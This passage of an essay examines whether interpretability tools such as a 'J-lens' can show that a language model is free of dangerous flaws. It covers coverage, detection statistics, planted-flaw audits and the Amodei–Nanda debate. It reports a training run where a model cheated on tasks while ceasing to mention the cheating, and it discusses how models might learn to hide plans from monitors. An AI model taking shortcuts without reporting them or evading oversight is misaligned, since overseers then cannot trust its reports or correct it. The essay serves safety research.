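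To get the probability below 1%, the developer would need tools that together find at least 91 of every 100 flaws. Getting it below 0.1% would take more than 99. A developer may need a probability that low if the flaw could cause a catastrophe. The detection rate required also depends on the prior, which is usually a guess.

Behavioural tests have the same difficulty. If a model makes no blackmail attempts in 180 independent runs, its true rate on those prompts could still be as high as 1.7%, at 95% confidence, and its rate on untested prompts could be higher.

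### Why nobody knows the coverage

Coverage matters most in this calculation because it sets a floor that better detection can't lower, but no one has measured coverage.

The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, but that figure does not show how much of the safety-relevant processing it covers. Coverage could be far above 10% if much of the remaining variance tracks punctuation and other details with no bearing on safety, or close to zero for a dangerous habit that operates mostly outside the J-space. To calculate coverage directly, researchers would need a list of all the processing that matters, and if they had one, they would no longer depend on a partial map.

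Counting concepts has the same problem. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might have a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the company would have found about 3% of the concepts. But the billion is a guess, and the percentage would be useful only if harmful concepts were as easy to find as others.

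There is probably no single figure for coverage, because it depends on the flaw. A plan the model has to work out in an unfamiliar situation is more likely to pass through the J-space than a well-practised habit. Antra, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out some less obvious gaps. A disposition that slightly shifts the probabilities of thousands of words, such as a tendency toward detachment, never pushes any one word to the top of the list. And since Anthropic computed the lens on sequences of 128 tokens, it may miss representations that matter only in much longer contexts, which agents routinely work in.

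Researchers could measure the share of flaws that a tool finds, which is cd in the formula, without measuring coverage separately. They would plant many different flaws in models, give the models to auditors who don't know what to look for, and count the successes. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of the flaw in both of their model organisms. Even if those two models had been a blind, random sample of flaws, this result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a tool that finds only 22% of flaws. Showing that a tool finds at least 91% at the same confidence would take 32 successes in a row.

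The planted flaws would also have to resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training, and there is no good way to check this. Researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of. A tool that found all 32 would deserve more trust than any current tool, but the result would still apply only to the kinds of flaw that were planted.

### When training acts on the readout

The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same, but a developer who finds a flaw will retrain the model and scan it again. Suppose that retraining removes the flaw half the time and otherwise moves it to a part of the model that the tool can't read. Every retrained model then gets a clean result, and half of them are still flawed. The tool is no worse than before, but a clean result after retraining doesn't help distinguish the fixed models from the flawed ones.

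Google has measured something like this in written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the figures, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage. During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

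Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that this number also grew by 26%. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a slight improvement.

Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating, though the comparison is between two small runs. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

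### Is an internal state like written reasoning?

Both can carry intermediate results that the model needs, and penalizing either may remove the sign of a problem without fixing the problem. But there are reasons to expect internal states to remain more reliable under such a penalty.

Ordinary training does not reward or penalise a J-lens readout, so a developer who only looks at the readouts puts no direct pressure on them. Discarding models with worrying readouts and keeping the others does apply some pressure, but choosing among a few finished models has far less effect than millions of training updates.

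Models also seem to have less control over their internal states than over their text. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores very highly on a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. Claude did badly at a comparable internal task, in which Gurnee and colleagues asked it to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept still reached the top five words of the readout in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of the trials and "damn" in 82%, and neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. These are different models and different tasks, and training might still teach a model to suppress thoughts that it can't suppress on request.

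Removing a concept from the J-space should also impair the model's performance when it needs that concept. A model can leave the word "cheat" out of its reasoning and still cheat, but if it used the J-space representation of cheating to plan the shortcut, losing that representation would disrupt the plan. It could avoid this disruption by representing the concept along another direction, or by practising the behaviour until it no longer needed the J-space. Mowshowitz expects a sufficiently capable model to do this under enough selection pressure. He also thinks that developers would probably see traces of the change while it was happening, and that scheming is much harder without explicit reasoning.

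Training a model not to write about cheating might also weaken the J-lens readout for cheating, even if nobody trained on the readout itself, because J-lens vectors represent what the model is disposed to say. No one seems to have repeated Google's measurements with a J-lens. In principle, researchers could test this simply by fitting a new lens at several points during this kind of training and checking whether "cheat" and "fake" still appear when the model takes a shortcut without saying so.

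Even training unrelated to monitoring changes the J-space a good deal. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user whose pain had gone after taking Tylenol. When the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, the finished model's readout showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in the middle of the user's sentence. The readout from the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, showed only "pain", "now" and "feels". A monitor calibrated on one version of a model therefore needs retesting on the next.

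Reflection training changes the content that a monitor would read. It made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more common in Haiku 4.5's readout. The model's behaviour also improved, but a monitor that treats "honestly" as a sign of good intentions would now detect the word more often because of the training. Researchers could test whether the word is still informative by comparing readouts from cases where the trained model still deceives with readouts from cases where it is honest.

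Mowshowitz worries that if a developer pushed the method harder, a model might learn to produce good reflections without the corresponding thoughts, or to have the thoughts without acting on them. Thinking along those lines is the easiest way to produce good reflections, but enough pressure could change that. Either outcome would break the link between what a model can say and how it reasons, which the J-lens depends on. This is less likely in Anthropic's experiment because it never rewarded the readout itself. Nobody has shown that the link does break, or how much training it would take.

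### The debate over interpretability as assurance

Amodei argued for using interpretability to test models in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compares the goal to a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. Developers would use it alongside training, much as a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a treatment and scans again. He set Anthropic the target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. His argument is strongest where behaviour is ambiguous, because a model that is good at deception may pass every behavioural test, and evidence that does not depend on its behaviour would then help.

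Nanda replied to hopes of this kind in May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He accepts that internal evidence can reveal things that behaviour conceals, but argues that it is less reliable than people expect. The tools make errors, the concepts they find leave part of each activation unexplained, and deception may not correspond to one clean representation. Above all, researchers who find no deception can't tell whether there was none or they missed it. He doesn't think behavioural methods can be highly reliable either, and recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

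Like Nanda, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic think the J-lens could be highly useful for flagging transcripts. They decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, or that every sophisticated plan must appear there, because a harmful behaviour could become automatic through practice and a plan could depend on a concept that has no single token. They say that people could rely on the tool more if further work showed how completely it covers the reasoning that matters for alignment. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

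Much of the apparent disagreement between Amodei and Nanda is about timing. Amodei describes a goal, while Nanda describes what he expects the methods to deliver. They still differ on whether anyone can reduce the share of missed problems enough, and know that they have. Nothing published since 2025 settles this in Amodei's favour. The J-lens finds things that earlier tools missed, but it came without an estimate of what it misses. Even meeting the 2027 target might not be enough to clear a model. A scan that found 60% of problems would detect most of them, but if the prior chance of a flaw were 10%, a clean result would still leave a 4.3% chance of one. With a scan that found 90% of problems, the remaining chance would be about 1.1%.

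The comparison with medicine is also weak because a model, unlike a tumour, may in effect adapt to the scanner if developers retrain it until the scan looks clean. To keep the second scan informative, developers would have to withhold at least one readout from every training decision, as they do with test data. That is difficult inside one company, where the people who see a worrying readout often have to fix the model too. The withheld readout would also have to come from a tool with different blind spots from the one in use.
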